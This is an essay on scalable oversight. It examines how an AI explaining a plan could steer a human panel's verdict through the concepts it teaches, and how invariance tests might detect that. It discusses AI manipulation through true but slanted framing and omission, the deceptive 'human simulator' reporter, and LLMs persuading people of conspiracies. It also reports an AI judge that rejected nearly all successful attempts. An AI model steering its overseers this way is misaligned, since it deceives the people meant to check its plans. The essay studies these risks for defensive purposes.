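# Testing whether a human verdict on an AI plan survives alternative conceptualizations

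## What is wrong with reaching a verdict in the teacher's own terms?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check. Complex plans are a hard case. Suppose an AI proposes a new way to manage a power grid or a river, and the people who must approve or reject the proposal lack the concepts to understand it. Somebody has to teach them those concepts first, and often only the AI that wrote the plan can do this.

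The *teacher* is the AI that proposes or explains a plan and teaches people the concepts for judging it. A *learner* is a person who studies those concepts and then gives a *verdict*, which is a decision to approve or reject the plan. The *vocabulary* is the set of concepts and distinctions someone uses to describe the plan; some authors call it an ontology or a conceptualization. People with different vocabularies notice different things about the same plan and count different things as drawbacks. A teacher that picks the vocabulary therefore has some influence over the verdict, even if everything it tells the learner is true. *Steering* means moving a verdict towards the teacher's preferred outcome by choosing the vocabulary, with or without false statements.

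### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess suggests that we would lose a lot by adopting the obvious safeguard of making the teacher explain itself in concepts people already have. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate, and it plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero that people do not have.

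In one of their examples, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead moved the bishop to g5, let Black chase it off by pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The detour is meant to draw the pawn to h6, which weakens Black's king enough that White can give up the queen a few moves later for a knight and a bishop. By the usual point count (nine for the queen, six for the other two pieces together), that is a bad trade, but it leaves White better off because the pawn is on h6. Otherwise White would be lost. A learner who judged the plan only by the point count would reject it, even though it is good.

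The researchers looked for such ideas by treating a concept as a direction in the space of AlphaZero's internal activations. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching a tree of continuations, so for every line of play it prefers there are others it rated worse. The researchers looked for the sparsest vector *v* that satisfies *v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻* at each step, where *z⁺* is the network's activation along the preferred line and *z⁻* is its activation along a worse one. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something. They then kept only the concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero did not already know but could learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games could reconstruct those concepts about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

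Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then attempted puzzles built on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. They learned from examples alone, without a name or description for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
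| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right for a study of four people. They concede that the lessons may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general. When they taught the weaker AlphaZero, they compared lessons on a concept with lessons on random positions. They made no such comparison for the grandmasters, so priming remains a possible explanation for the gains.

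An answer counted as correct when it matched AlphaZero's, and this way of scoring matters more for judging plans. It does little harm in chess, because anyone who doubts the teacher can play the game out, and checkmate is the same whatever concepts the players use. A plan for a river has no comparable test. If the learners end up agreeing with the teacher about the plan, the score would be the same whether they had been taught or steered.

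Later work makes it more likely that people will need new concepts, and that AI systems will be able to supply them in words. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* reports on a model that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encode familiar human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy falls to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, found that leading language models explain chess moves poorly, mostly by describing the surface of the board. Their method looks for properties that appear after one move but not after its rival, and it nearly tripled the models' average score on a test of whether explanations carry over to new positions. This is a sensible test of whether a concept is real, but a slanted concept can also pass it.

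In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) go further and propose models that teach people superhuman concepts in conversation, keeping track of what each person knows and misunderstands. A model could use this information to correct a person's misunderstandings or to exploit them. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues say that the method relies on a cooperative model and may be the wrong tool for a deceptive one.

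### A reservoir plan

In an invented case, a river authority asks an AI for a better way to operate its reservoir, and a panel of nine people must approve or reject the plan. The AI's plan raises the water supply in dry years by 12%. Its schedule of releases is too intricate for the panel to follow, so the AI teaches them two concepts. "Guaranteed yield" is the amount of water the reservoir can deliver even in a dry year. "Wasted release" is water that leaves the dam without reaching any of the authority's customers. The panel members soon learn to work out, for any month in the schedule, how much guaranteed yield it adds and how much wasted release it avoids. The plan does well on both measures, and the panel approves it.

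Some of the "wasted" water, however, soaks through the riverbed and refills wells downstream. The panel's totals include this water but count it as waste, so every litre the plan keeps from the wells appears as a saving. This is *misdescription*, in which a relevant consideration is present but its class or name distorts its weight.

As the wells keep drawing water that the river no longer replaces, the clay under the valley compacts and the ground sinks permanently. Neither concept covers this. It is a case of *omission*, where a relevant consideration has no place in the vocabulary and nobody raises it. A panel member who is uneasy about the word "wasted" can at least ask where the water goes, but nothing she has been shown prompts her to ask about the ground.

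The panel's approval is no evidence that the plan is good, because the panel would probably have approved a bad plan too, provided it scored well on guaranteed yield and wasted release. The plan may still be good. The region may need the water so badly that a fully informed panel would accept dry wells and sinking land.

### Why checking each statement would not have helped

A fact-checker could go through the AI's whole reservoir briefing and find nothing to correct. The 12% is accurate, and so are the release figures, given the definition. The briefing would also pass the grading rules in *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of detecting sabotage and deception in language models. Those rules count an answer as truthful if it misleads only by selective emphasis or by leaving out detail that nobody requested, which is reasonable for researchers who need clear labels. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal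 methods for fact-checking, acknowledges that even a logically sound claim can mislead, because readers infer more than the premises support.

Current language models slant true information when given a reason to. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations sets of six facts, three favourable and three adverse, and asked for a short summary to help someone make a decision. Each model wrote one summary under neutral instructions and another on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as enrolling more families in an insurance plan. Across 160 scenarios, the models included 99.6% of the adverse facts under neutral instructions and 98.5% with the goal. But with the goal, all 12 tended to put favourable facts earlier and describe the facts in more flattering language. In one summary, an $8,900 limit on a family's costs became "just $8,900", and a refusal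 to cover out-of-network care except in listed emergencies became an "emergency safety net".

Two readers compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which was which. Among the pairs with the highest distortion scores, they picked the goal-driven summary as creating too favourable an impression in 28 of 50 judgments, compared with 7 of 50 among the pairs with the lowest scores. This result applies only partly to the reservoir. Nobody in the study learned a new concept or made a real decision, and because the six facts were fixed in advance, the study could not detect a consideration missing from the list. It does show that a summary can pass checks for truth and coverage and still bias the reader.

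Omission is harder. The best-known treatment of it, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what the camera would show after each of many possible sequences of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted video people like best. Most sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge them by the video. A video can look good because the diamond is safe or because the actions tampered with the camera, and people approve both kinds. Yet a system that correctly predicts the faked video must in some sense know about the tampering, since the tampering produces the picture. The problem is how to get that knowledge out of the system.

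One could train part of the system, a "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room, using cases simple enough for people to know the answer. But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" puts the system's knowledge into human terms, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that answer. They agree wherever people can tell what happened and disagree where people are fooled, which is where an honest answer matters. Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress on this problem by the end of 2022. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still starts from the same two reporters, and that year the AI company Anthropic listed the problem on its research blog among alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

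Christiano and colleagues also considered teaching as a solution, with AI assistants passing on as much of the system's understanding as they can. But even if the assistants are honest, the system may pick up knowledge in training that would take far more resources to explain than it took to learn. A plan could then depend on something that no feasible lesson includes. So an omission need not be deliberate, and finding one does not by itself prove steering.

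Even a full solution to the problem as they pose it would only partly protect the river panel. They restrict themselves to a "narrow" version, which covers only questions that already mean something to people and have an unambiguous answer for anyone who understands what is going on. "Will the land sink?" is such a question, and an honest reporter would answer yes if anyone thought to ask. The narrow version doesn't cover "Is this release wasted?" because the answer depends on what one counts as waste.

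The narrow version also leaves out what they call subtle manipulation. In their example, a brilliant marketer picks a ten-second advertisement from many possible ones, and five years later a viewer decides to devote his time to making paperclips. Nothing ever looked wrong to him. As a tentative defence, they compare his conclusion with what he would have thought after seeing other advertisements. Beforehand he would have had no strong preference among them, and after almost any other one he would have thought the paperclips a bad idea. That makes his actual conclusion suspect, even if nobody can say how the advertisement worked. They admit that making this precise raises many complications. Still, the comparison doesn't depend on finding a false statement, and one can try something similar with vocabularies.

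### Four ways to test the verdict

Four kinds of test check whether the vocabulary influenced the verdict. Much of the evidence about them comes from economics, psychology and experiments with debating AI systems, which addressed related questions. In an *invariance test*, people judge the same plan again in vocabularies from independent sources, such as a well owner or a geologist, to see whether the verdict stays the same. A *counter-teacher* is a second teacher who is rewarded for overturning the first one's verdict and may propose a different vocabulary for the plan. Learners can also raise their own objections; a panel member might ask where the wasted water goes. The fourth test is a deliberate search for considerations nobody has mentioned, such as the sinking land.

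## How can true statements in well-chosen concepts mislead?

Steering can work even on someone who reasons carefully and hears only accurate facts, as two models from economics show. In one, a persuader offers a new interpretation of facts that everyone already knows. In the other, the persuader also chooses which facts people learn. The persuader corresponds to the teacher, and the person he wants to convince corresponds to the learner.

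### An entrepreneur with a mixed record

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, imagine an investor who must decide whether to back an entrepreneur's sixth company. The first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. The investor starts with no idea how good the entrepreneur is, so she treats every chance of success, θ, from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She also assumes, correctly in this example, that θ has stayed the same throughout. Bayes' rule then puts the chance that the next company succeeds at (successes + 1) / (companies + 2), which is 4/7, or about 57%.

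A persuader who wants her to invest tells her that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so θ took a new value and only the last three companies count. The same rule now gives 4/5, or 80%.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people adopt whichever interpretation makes the known facts most probable. If *h* is the record, *d* the investor's own interpretation and *m* the persuader's, she adopts *m* when

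Pr(*h* | *m*) = ∫ Pr(*h* | θ, *m*) dμ₀(θ) ≥ ∫ Pr(*h* | θ, *d*) dμ₀(θ) = Pr(*h* | *d*)

Here μ₀ is what she believed about θ before she saw the record. Each side of the inequality takes the probability of the record for a given θ and averages it over all the values θ might have. If θ never changed, the probability of two failures followed by three successes is

∫₀¹ (1 − θ)² θ³ dθ = 1/60, or about 1.7%.

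If θ changed after the second failure, it is

∫₀¹ (1 − θ)² dθ × ∫₀¹ θ³ dθ = 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or about 8.3%.

The investor adopts the false interpretation because the record is five times as probable under it as under the true one. It fits so well because the persuader looked at the record first and placed the entrepreneur's change exactly where the failures stopped. A change at any other point would have fitted less well and predicted less success. The investor's rule does not account for the persuader choosing the interpretation after seeing the record. A fact-checker would not help much either, because on this record the claim that the entrepreneur changed looks better supported than the truth.

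### How far a story can move people

The persuader can't make people believe just anything. In another of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples, a saver thinks only 20% of actively managed funds are good, and he will buy into one only if he thinks it at least 50% likely to be good. The fund on offer had high returns last year. He believes good funds have high returns 75% of the time and bad funds 25% of the time, so the overall chance of high returns was 35%. Seeing them raises his estimate that the fund is good to 43%, which is not enough for him to buy.

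Suppose a broker tells the saver that only good funds ever have high returns. If he believed this, the fund's high returns would make him certain that it is good. But good funds are rare, so high returns would have only a 20% chance if the broker were right. His own view gives them a 35% chance, so he rejects the broker's story as too good to be true. The broker can persuade him with a weaker claim, that good funds always have high returns and bad funds have them 18.75% of the time. This also gives high returns a 35% chance, so he accepts it, raises his estimate that the fund is good to 57%, and buys.

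The same trade-off holds for any story. By Bayes' rule, a person's new belief in some state of the world ω is the old belief, multiplied by the probability of the facts if ω is true and divided by their overall probability. The multiplier can't exceed 1. A story that makes ω five times as credible as before can therefore give the facts a probability of at most one fifth. The story must also fit at least as well as what the person already believes, which puts a ceiling on the new belief:

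μ(ω) ≤ μ₀(ω) / Pr(*h* | *d*)

For the saver, the ceiling is 20% / 35%, which is also 57%. If he had thought only 10% of funds were good, the ceiling would have been 33%, and no story about last year's returns could have persuaded him to buy.

Persuaders can therefore change people's beliefs most when people's own understanding explains the facts badly. Even the true interpretation gave the entrepreneur's record a probability of only 1/60. If the investor were willing to consider any interpretation, the persuader could raise her estimate to 99%.

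More information doesn't necessarily protect the person judging a plan. Any particular long and noisy record is improbable, so a longer one gives a persuader more room to find a story that makes it look inevitable. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that only facts with a single accepted interpretation reliably constrain a persuader.

They find the same thing in *Good to Great*, Jim Collins's bestselling book about 11 companies that had far outperformed the stock market for 15 years. When Collins wrote it, the idea that these companies had changed for the better explained 30 years of returns eight times as well as the idea that they had been lucky. Over the next two decades, the companies did slightly worse than the market. With those years included, a change for the better explains the returns 25% less well than luck does. Later evidence corrected the story, but a panel has to approve or reject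 a plan before such evidence exists.

### How one more true fact can establish a false cause

The investor at least knew all the facts, but in *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026), the persuader chooses which variables people know about. The paper's main example is the MBA, a business degree whose holders earn more than other people. Suppose the degree itself adds nothing to earnings. People with more ability and better social skills are more likely to take an MBA and also more likely to earn well. Job experience also raises earnings but is unrelated to who takes the degree.

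A business school wants an employee to believe that an MBA raises earnings. A "naive" employee, in Burkovskaya and Starkov's terms, accepts any causal story that agrees with the data, so the correlation between MBAs and earnings alone convinces her. A "sophisticated" employee accepts a causal claim only if it holds in every causal diagram that agrees with the data, so she is not convinced. High earners may be the people who go on to take MBAs.

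The school then runs a campaign with the slogan "Experience + MBA = More Pay!" and draws her attention to job experience. All its data are accurate. She sees no relation between experience and having an MBA across the whole population, but among people with the same earnings, those with less experience more often have an MBA. Someone who reached a given salary with little experience probably had some other advantage, and people with such advantages are more likely to have an MBA.

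She compares these two observations with the diagrams that could link the three variables.

| Diagram | Experience and MBA, whole population | Experience and MBA, people with equal earnings |
|---|---|---|
| MBA → earnings → experience | related | unrelated |
| Experience → earnings → MBA | related | unrelated |
| MBA ← earnings → experience | related | unrelated |
| MBA → earnings ← experience | unrelated | related |
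| What the employee observes | unrelated | related |

Only the diagram in which the MBA raises earnings fits what she observes. Her reasoning is valid as long as these three variables are the only ones that matter, but her conclusion is false. Ability and social skills, which nobody has mentioned, produce the same pattern. What she has learned about experience does rule out high earnings leading people to take MBAs, but she wrongly assumes that this leaves only one explanation.

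The trick needs only one extra variable that affects the outcome and is unrelated to the supposed cause. Correcting the false belief can take many more variables, because the employee's boss would have to tell her about every common cause.

If high earnings really led people to take MBAs, the school couldn't convince a sophisticated employee that the degree raises earnings, whichever true variables it selected. Burkovskaya and Starkov prove that, whatever the school discloses, at least one diagram that agrees with the data keeps the true direction, and she accepts a claim only when all such diagrams support it. The school also can't persuade her of a link between two uncorrelated variables. It can therefore convince her of a false causal claim only if some hidden common cause connects the two variables.

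### What this means for the river panel

Both mechanisms could affect the panel judging the reservoir plan. Suppose the river authority had already tried the AI's schedule for five years at a smaller dam, where water levels in the wells downstream fell in the first two years and held steady in the next three. If the chance of a steady year never changed, the panel should estimate a 57% chance that next year will be steady. Now the AI teaches them the concept of a "settling-in period", which covers the first two years, and their estimate rises to 80%. The concept may not describe any real change at the dam, but it fits the records five times as well as the view that nothing changed.

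The AI could also mislead the panel about causes. Suppose harvests in the valley are better in years when the dam holds back more water, because a rainy spring both fills the reservoir and waters the fields. The AI tells the panel about fertilizer use, which affects harvests but is unrelated to the dam. A panel that considers only the water held back, fertilizer use and harvests will conclude that holding back water improves harvests. This is steering by omission, because nobody has mentioned the spring rain.

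But the models don't fully cover the two problems in the original briefing. "Wasted release" is a definition, so no record of the river could fit it badly. Schwartzstein and Sunderam hold fixed what people want and study only what they expect to happen, so the limit on persuasion doesn't apply to a teacher who relabels a loss as a saving.

Burkovskaya and Starkov's guarantee covers only variables that somebody has disclosed, and the AI doesn't have to mention the sinking ground. If the panel had good records of both the ground level and the water held back, the AI couldn't hide the connection between them.

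### Would experts fall for this?

Above all, both models assume that people don't come up with their own interpretations. Schwartzstein and Sunderam compare the receiver to the audience at a comedy show, who can tell whether a joke is funny but couldn't have written it. Burkovskaya and Starkov assume that their employee never considers that a variable she hasn't heard of might exist. They cite experiments by Kendall and Oprea, in which people struggled to form their own account of data, and by Ambuehl and Thysen, in which people were good at rejecting accounts that the data contradict.

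This assumption fails for experts in their own field. A labour economist who saw the school's campaign would think of ability as a hidden common cause. A diagram that includes it fits the data as well as the school's diagram, so she would not accept the claim. Similarly, a hydrologist on the river panel would probably ask about groundwater. But an AI has to teach people new concepts precisely when their existing ones are inadequate, and an expert may then do little better than anyone else. Always allowing for hidden causes would not fully solve the problem either, because a hidden cause can explain any data, as Burkovskaya and Starkov point out. The panel would still need some way to choose between explanations.

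Schwartzstein and Sunderam also assume that people ignore the persuader's motives and forget that he chose his story after seeing the facts. Experts know about both dangers but may not know how much to correct for them. When Schwartzstein and Sunderam change their model so that people require a story to fit the facts better if they know the persuader is biased, misleading persuasion still works, and people also respond less to evidence in general.

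The models also assume that the saver already knows how common good funds are and that the broker cannot change this belief directly. This assumption makes the models too optimistic about a panel. Without it, nothing would limit how far the broker could persuade the saver. An AI that introduces people to an unfamiliar field may well give them their sense of what is normal in it, such as how much water a well-run dam loses in a typical year.

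Burkovskaya and Starkov's employee has perfect data but can't run experiments. A river authority's few decades of records may be too noisy to show whether two variables are related at all, which weakens both the AI's case and the panel's defences. But the authority could vary the water releases itself and measure what happens to the harvests, which would show whether holding back water helps.

### How people respond to supplied interpretations

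Experiments suggest that people often, but far from always, settle on the interpretation that best fits the evidence. In *Weighting Competing Models*, Aina and Schneider (2026) gave people a piece of evidence and two accounts of how it might have arisen, and told them what each account implied, without anyone trying to persuade them. In about a third of the answers, people relied entirely on the account that fitted better. Only 8% of the answers matched Bayes' rule, which weights each account by how well it explains the evidence. Some people judged the same pair of accounts twice and happened to see opposite evidence the second time. In half of these cases, both pieces of evidence made the person more confident of the same conclusion.

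Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, added a persuader. Investors saw whether a company had succeeded or failed in each of ten years and had to estimate its current chance of success. They knew that the company had changed its chief executive, but not when. An adviser sent each investor a story that gave the year of the change and the chance of success before and after it. Some advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was high, some if it was low, and some if it was accurate. Investors knew about these three types but not which one they had.

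The advisers moved investors' estimates in the direction that paid the advisers, even when investors knew that the advisers had no information beyond the public record. In a separate round, investors chose between an adviser's story and the true process behind the data, and 49% chose the story. Barron and Fries also tested three ways of protecting investors, including having them form their own view of the record first, but none brought the average estimate closer to the truth. This is discouraging for the hope that learners can protect themselves by thinking before the teacher speaks, although the participants were online volunteers judging an invented company. The advisers could also state false numbers, so the experiment tests the power of a well-fitting story more than the power of true statements.

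In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers had an AI argue for a conspiracy theory in conversation. When they told it to use only accurate information, it still strengthened people's belief, by 64% as much as it did without that instruction. The researchers think it did so by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context and placing true claims side by side so that they implied a false conclusion. With the instruction, arguments against conspiracy theories became more persuasive than arguments for them. The AI may not have followed the instruction perfectly, so some of the remaining effect may come from factual errors.

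People sometimes notice that an explanation is slanted even when it looks fairly well supported. In *Grounded but Misleading*, An, Ng and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people to rate AI explanations of scam messages. Some explanations cited the real warning signs but played them down, for instance by describing a demand to update bank details as a routine security procedure. When these explanations drew on cues that a scam detector had picked out, they scored 3.66 out of 5 for their use of evidence but only 3.00 for helpfulness. Explanations that treated the warning signs as warnings mostly scored between 4.0 and 4.4 for helpfulness and similar qualities. An and colleagues collected ratings, so it remains unclear how many people would have trusted the scam.

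In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people did not rely more on wrong AI advice when it came with quoted evidence and an explanation of how that evidence bore on the AI's conclusion than when it came with no explanation. The researchers suggest that quoted evidence makes flaws easier to spot, but warn that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), advisers argued for right or wrong answers to factual questions, and people who didn't much enjoy effortful thinking were easier to persuade. This gives some reason to expect more resistance from an expert panel. But most adults already know what a scam looks like and can compare an explanation with that knowledge, whereas the river panel has only the concepts that the AI taught it.

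## Does a verdict that changes under other concepts show steering?

Suppose the river panel judges the reservoir plan again, this time in a well owner's concepts, and rejects it. Whether this shows that the AI steered the first verdict depends on how the two descriptions differ. If they state the same facts in different words, the panel has contradicted itself, but if the second includes something the first left out, the panel may have changed its verdict because of the new information.

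### The same facts in different words

Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call the underlying principle invariance: different descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference. They report that all theorists of rational choice accept this principle, though theorists have given up others. Two descriptions count as describing the same choice if the person deciding would agree, on reflection, that they do.

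People often violate the principle. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman 2001) recounts Tversky and Kahneman's best-known experiment, in which people chose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of the people who read this version, 72% chose the certain programme. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, so that 400 people would die for certain under the first, and 78% of that group chose the gamble.

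Sometimes a new description also shows which choice was the mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance to gain $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000

Most people (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750, so it is better whether you win or lose. When people saw the totals, they always chose the better pair. Adding up the gambles shows which pair is better because everyone agrees that money is what counts. The river panel has no such common unit until it decides whether water in a well counts.

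Druckman notes that these effects tend to disappear when people have to give reasons for their decisions, so a panel that must justify its verdict may be harder to sway with wording alone. In his version of the disease problem, the share choosing the certain programme fell from 68% to 24% when the description switched from lives saved to deaths, but only from 74% to 59% when that programme carried the name of the person's own political party. Expertise may not help. Tversky and Kahneman describe a 1982 study by McNeil and colleagues in which wording swayed experienced physicians no less than patients when they chose between cancer treatments. Evidence about real plans is scarce. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman, in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, point out that almost no political science research on framing has tested equivalent descriptions of actual problems and their possible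 solutions.

Even logically equivalent descriptions can give people a good reason to choose differently. Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that a speaker's choice of words can carry information. An engineer who says a reservoir is "down to half" suggests that it was fuller before, while "up to half" suggests it was emptier. A changed preference is clearly irrational only if the choice of words tells the listener nothing relevant.

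### Different facts brought forward

Other descriptions are not equivalent. Druckman distinguishes equivalency framing, which restates the same information, from emphasis framing, which draws attention to different considerations. Someone might support a hate group's right to rally when the discussion is about free speech, then oppose it when the discussion turns to public safety. This doesn't violate invariance, because the person may have decided that safety matters more.

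The second answer can be the more considered one. In an old American survey, 36% of people said the United States should let in reporters from Communist countries, compared with 73% of those who had first answered whether a Communist country should let in American reporters. It would be odd to call the earlier question a trick, since it brought fairness to mind.

The reservoir plan allows both kinds of redescription. If the panel keeps the AI's definition of "wasted release" but calls it "unbilled release", only the name changes, so a different verdict would suggest that the word "wasted" had influenced the panel. The well owner, however, would distinguish water that refills wells from water that runs out to sea. The AI's vocabulary lacks this distinction, so the panel could reasonably change its mind after learning it. A geologist would add that the ground is sinking, which is missing from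 the AI's totals.

Changing only the names gives the cleanest evidence of steering, but it can reveal only loaded words, not omissions. Introducing new distinctions can reveal more, though the verdict may then change for reasons other than steering. The two kinds of change can be hard to tell apart. For example, researchers have treated "poor people" and "people on welfare" as two wordings of one survey question, but as Druckman points out, many poor people are not on welfare.

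### Keeping only the preferences that no frame reverses

Economists have worked out what one can still conclude about a person's preferences when her choices depend on the description. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, write a choice as a pair. *A* is the set of options, and *f* is the frame, meaning anything the person observes that affects her choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. The order of names on a ballot is an example. If *c*(*A*, *f*) is the option she picks, then *x* ranks above *y* only when

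*c*({*x*, *y*}, *f*) = *x* for every frame *f*.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, independently developed a similar rule. They rank *x* above *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the other options and circumstances. They prove that these rankings never form a cycle, so at least one option in any finite set has nothing ranked above it. They also prove that no other rule can rank more pairs of options without sometimes overruling a choice the person made.

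The drawback is that many options end up unranked. Suppose the river panel compares the AI's plan, a milder version of it, and the current schedule.

| Vocabulary | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's | AI's plan | Milder plan | Current schedule |
| The well owner's | Milder plan | Current schedule | AI's plan |

The preference for the milder plan over the current schedule is the only one that holds in both vocabularies, so the AI's plan is unranked against either alternative. Adding a third vocabulary could remove that ranking but could never restore a lost one. If each vocabulary produced a random ranking, five rankings would all match on only one pair of plans in 16, on average. Rankings from real vocabularies should match more often, but Bernheim and Rangel concede that their own rankings can be "extremely coarse" when choices conflict badly.

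Bernheim and Rangel accept the ambiguity, but a panel has to approve or reject the plan. If it approves only plans that pass in every vocabulary, one unfavourable vocabulary is enough to block a plan.

One way to recover some rankings is to ignore choices that people made without understanding their options. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, which doesn't show that they wanted to be hit by a car. For the same reason, the panel could set aside an approval it gave before it knew about the sinking ground. But it can't simply ask itself which vocabulary it prefers, because it would already be thinking in one when it chose. Bernheim and Rangel point out that a choice between choices is just another choice, which people also make under particular conditions.

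Salant and Rubinstein warn against treating relevant information as a frame. Their theory therefore fits a change from "wasted" to "unbilled" much better than it fits the well owner's distinction or the geologist's warning.

### When the older concepts are at fault

The main objection to invariance tests is that a good new concept ought to change people's verdicts. AlphaZero's queen sacrifice looks like a mistake if you count piece values, and people can judge it correctly only with the newer concept. If people approved only plans that looked good under every set of concepts, they would reject those whose merits their old concepts can't express, and these are the plans they most need a teacher to explain.

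Research on AI judges, which are models that grade the work of other models, suggests a partial answer. A good judge has to meet two requirements: its verdict should stay the same when only the presentation changes, and it should change when the right answer changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measure the two separately. If *J*(*x*) is the verdict on an item *x* and *T* is an edit to that item, then

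*S* = Pr[*J*(*x*) = *J*(*Tx*)] for edits that leave the right answer unchanged

*R* = Pr[*J*(*x*) ≠ *J*(*Tx*)] for edits that change the right answer.

*S* measures invariance and *R* measures sensitivity, and a judge can score high on one but low on the other. A judge that always gives the same verdict has perfect invariance and no sensitivity. The reverse is true of a judge that changes its verdict after every edit.

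Chen and colleagues asked seven AI judges whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence for them. Some edits changed only a claim's style. Others made the claim broader, such as by extending a result from one river basin to all basins, or more confident, such as by removing "may". Human annotators decided which edits changed the right answer. With the judges set to comparable levels of invariance, *S* averaged 0.945 but *R* only 0.319. The judges looked reliable but missed about two thirds of the edits that changed the right answer.

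Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*. They showed AI judges pictures of an agent moving through a simple simulated world and asked whether it had completed its task. One model, GPT-5.4, gave consistent verdicts whether the pictures came separately or on a single sheet, because it rejected almost everything. It accepted only 6% of the successful attempts.

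The same check can show when an old vocabulary should not be able to block a plan. A player who goes by the point count will reject AlphaZero's sacrifice, but he will also reject a blunder that loses the queen for the same two pieces, so his rejection doesn't distinguish the sacrifice from the blunder. The river authority could check its own vocabularies by testing whether people using each one can tell good plans from bad ones among past plans with known results.

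The AI's concepts need checking as well. Suppose the panel considers the same release schedule for a valley with softer clay, where the ground would sink twice as far. Guaranteed yield and wasted release would be identical, so the panel would approve this plan too. That would show that its approval doesn't depend on how far the ground sinks. But someone has to think of the ground before setting up this comparison, so it can't reveal an omission that nobody suspects.

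The evidence also comes from AI judges. The researchers could get the right answers from human annotators or a simulator, but a panel judging a new kind of plan has neither, and its past plans may differ too much from the new one to be a fair test.

### When the choice of concept depends on values

Sometimes no test of this kind can settle which vocabulary is better, because people's values determine how a concept should apply to a new case. If an operation turned a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules, every organ would work, but the dog would starve because its body could no longer use any food on Earth. Someone who asked only whether the dog's organs were healthy would get a misleading yes. The same operation on a diamond would make no difference to its owner. The geometry is the same in both cases, but people care about different things in a dog and in a diamond.

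A similar question is whether water that refills a private well is "wasted". Two people could agree on where every litre goes and still disagree, because one of them thinks the authority owes something to well owners. If the verdict changes between their vocabularies, the panel has found a value judgment built into the AI's definition, which is worth knowing even if the AI did not intend to influence anyone.

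Values don't make every case doubtful. Almost everyone would agree that a burst dam has failed. The panel can also look for a version of the plan that avoids the dispute, such as one that keeps the wells full. Then it wouldn't need to decide whether that water counts as waste.

### Counsel and manipulation

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that anyone can draw a principled line between counseling people and manipulating them. People usually think of an action as manipulated if it ultimately comes from someone else's will. But everything a person wants has earlier causes, including what other people have told her, so tracing an action back through its causes never reaches an uncaused will. In practice, Byrnes says, people tend to call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation"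 if they don't.

Byrnes considers several ways to tell whether an AI has steered someone and finds problems with each. One is to compare what a person wants after talking to the AI with what she would have wanted if it had done nothing, but learning a true fact can also change what someone wants. Another is to ask whether the AI moved her towards or away from the conclusion she would reach after unlimited reflection. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but he is unsure that such reflection has a single well-defined result, and he doesn't know how to train an AI to aim for it.

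A third idea is to build an AI that doesn't care what people end up wanting. Byrnes objects that an AI can't explain something new and unintuitive unless it cares whether the listener understands, and that changing what people believe often changes what they want. The river panel won't understand the plan unless the AI tries to change how its members think, which makes it hard for the AI to be a neutral teacher.

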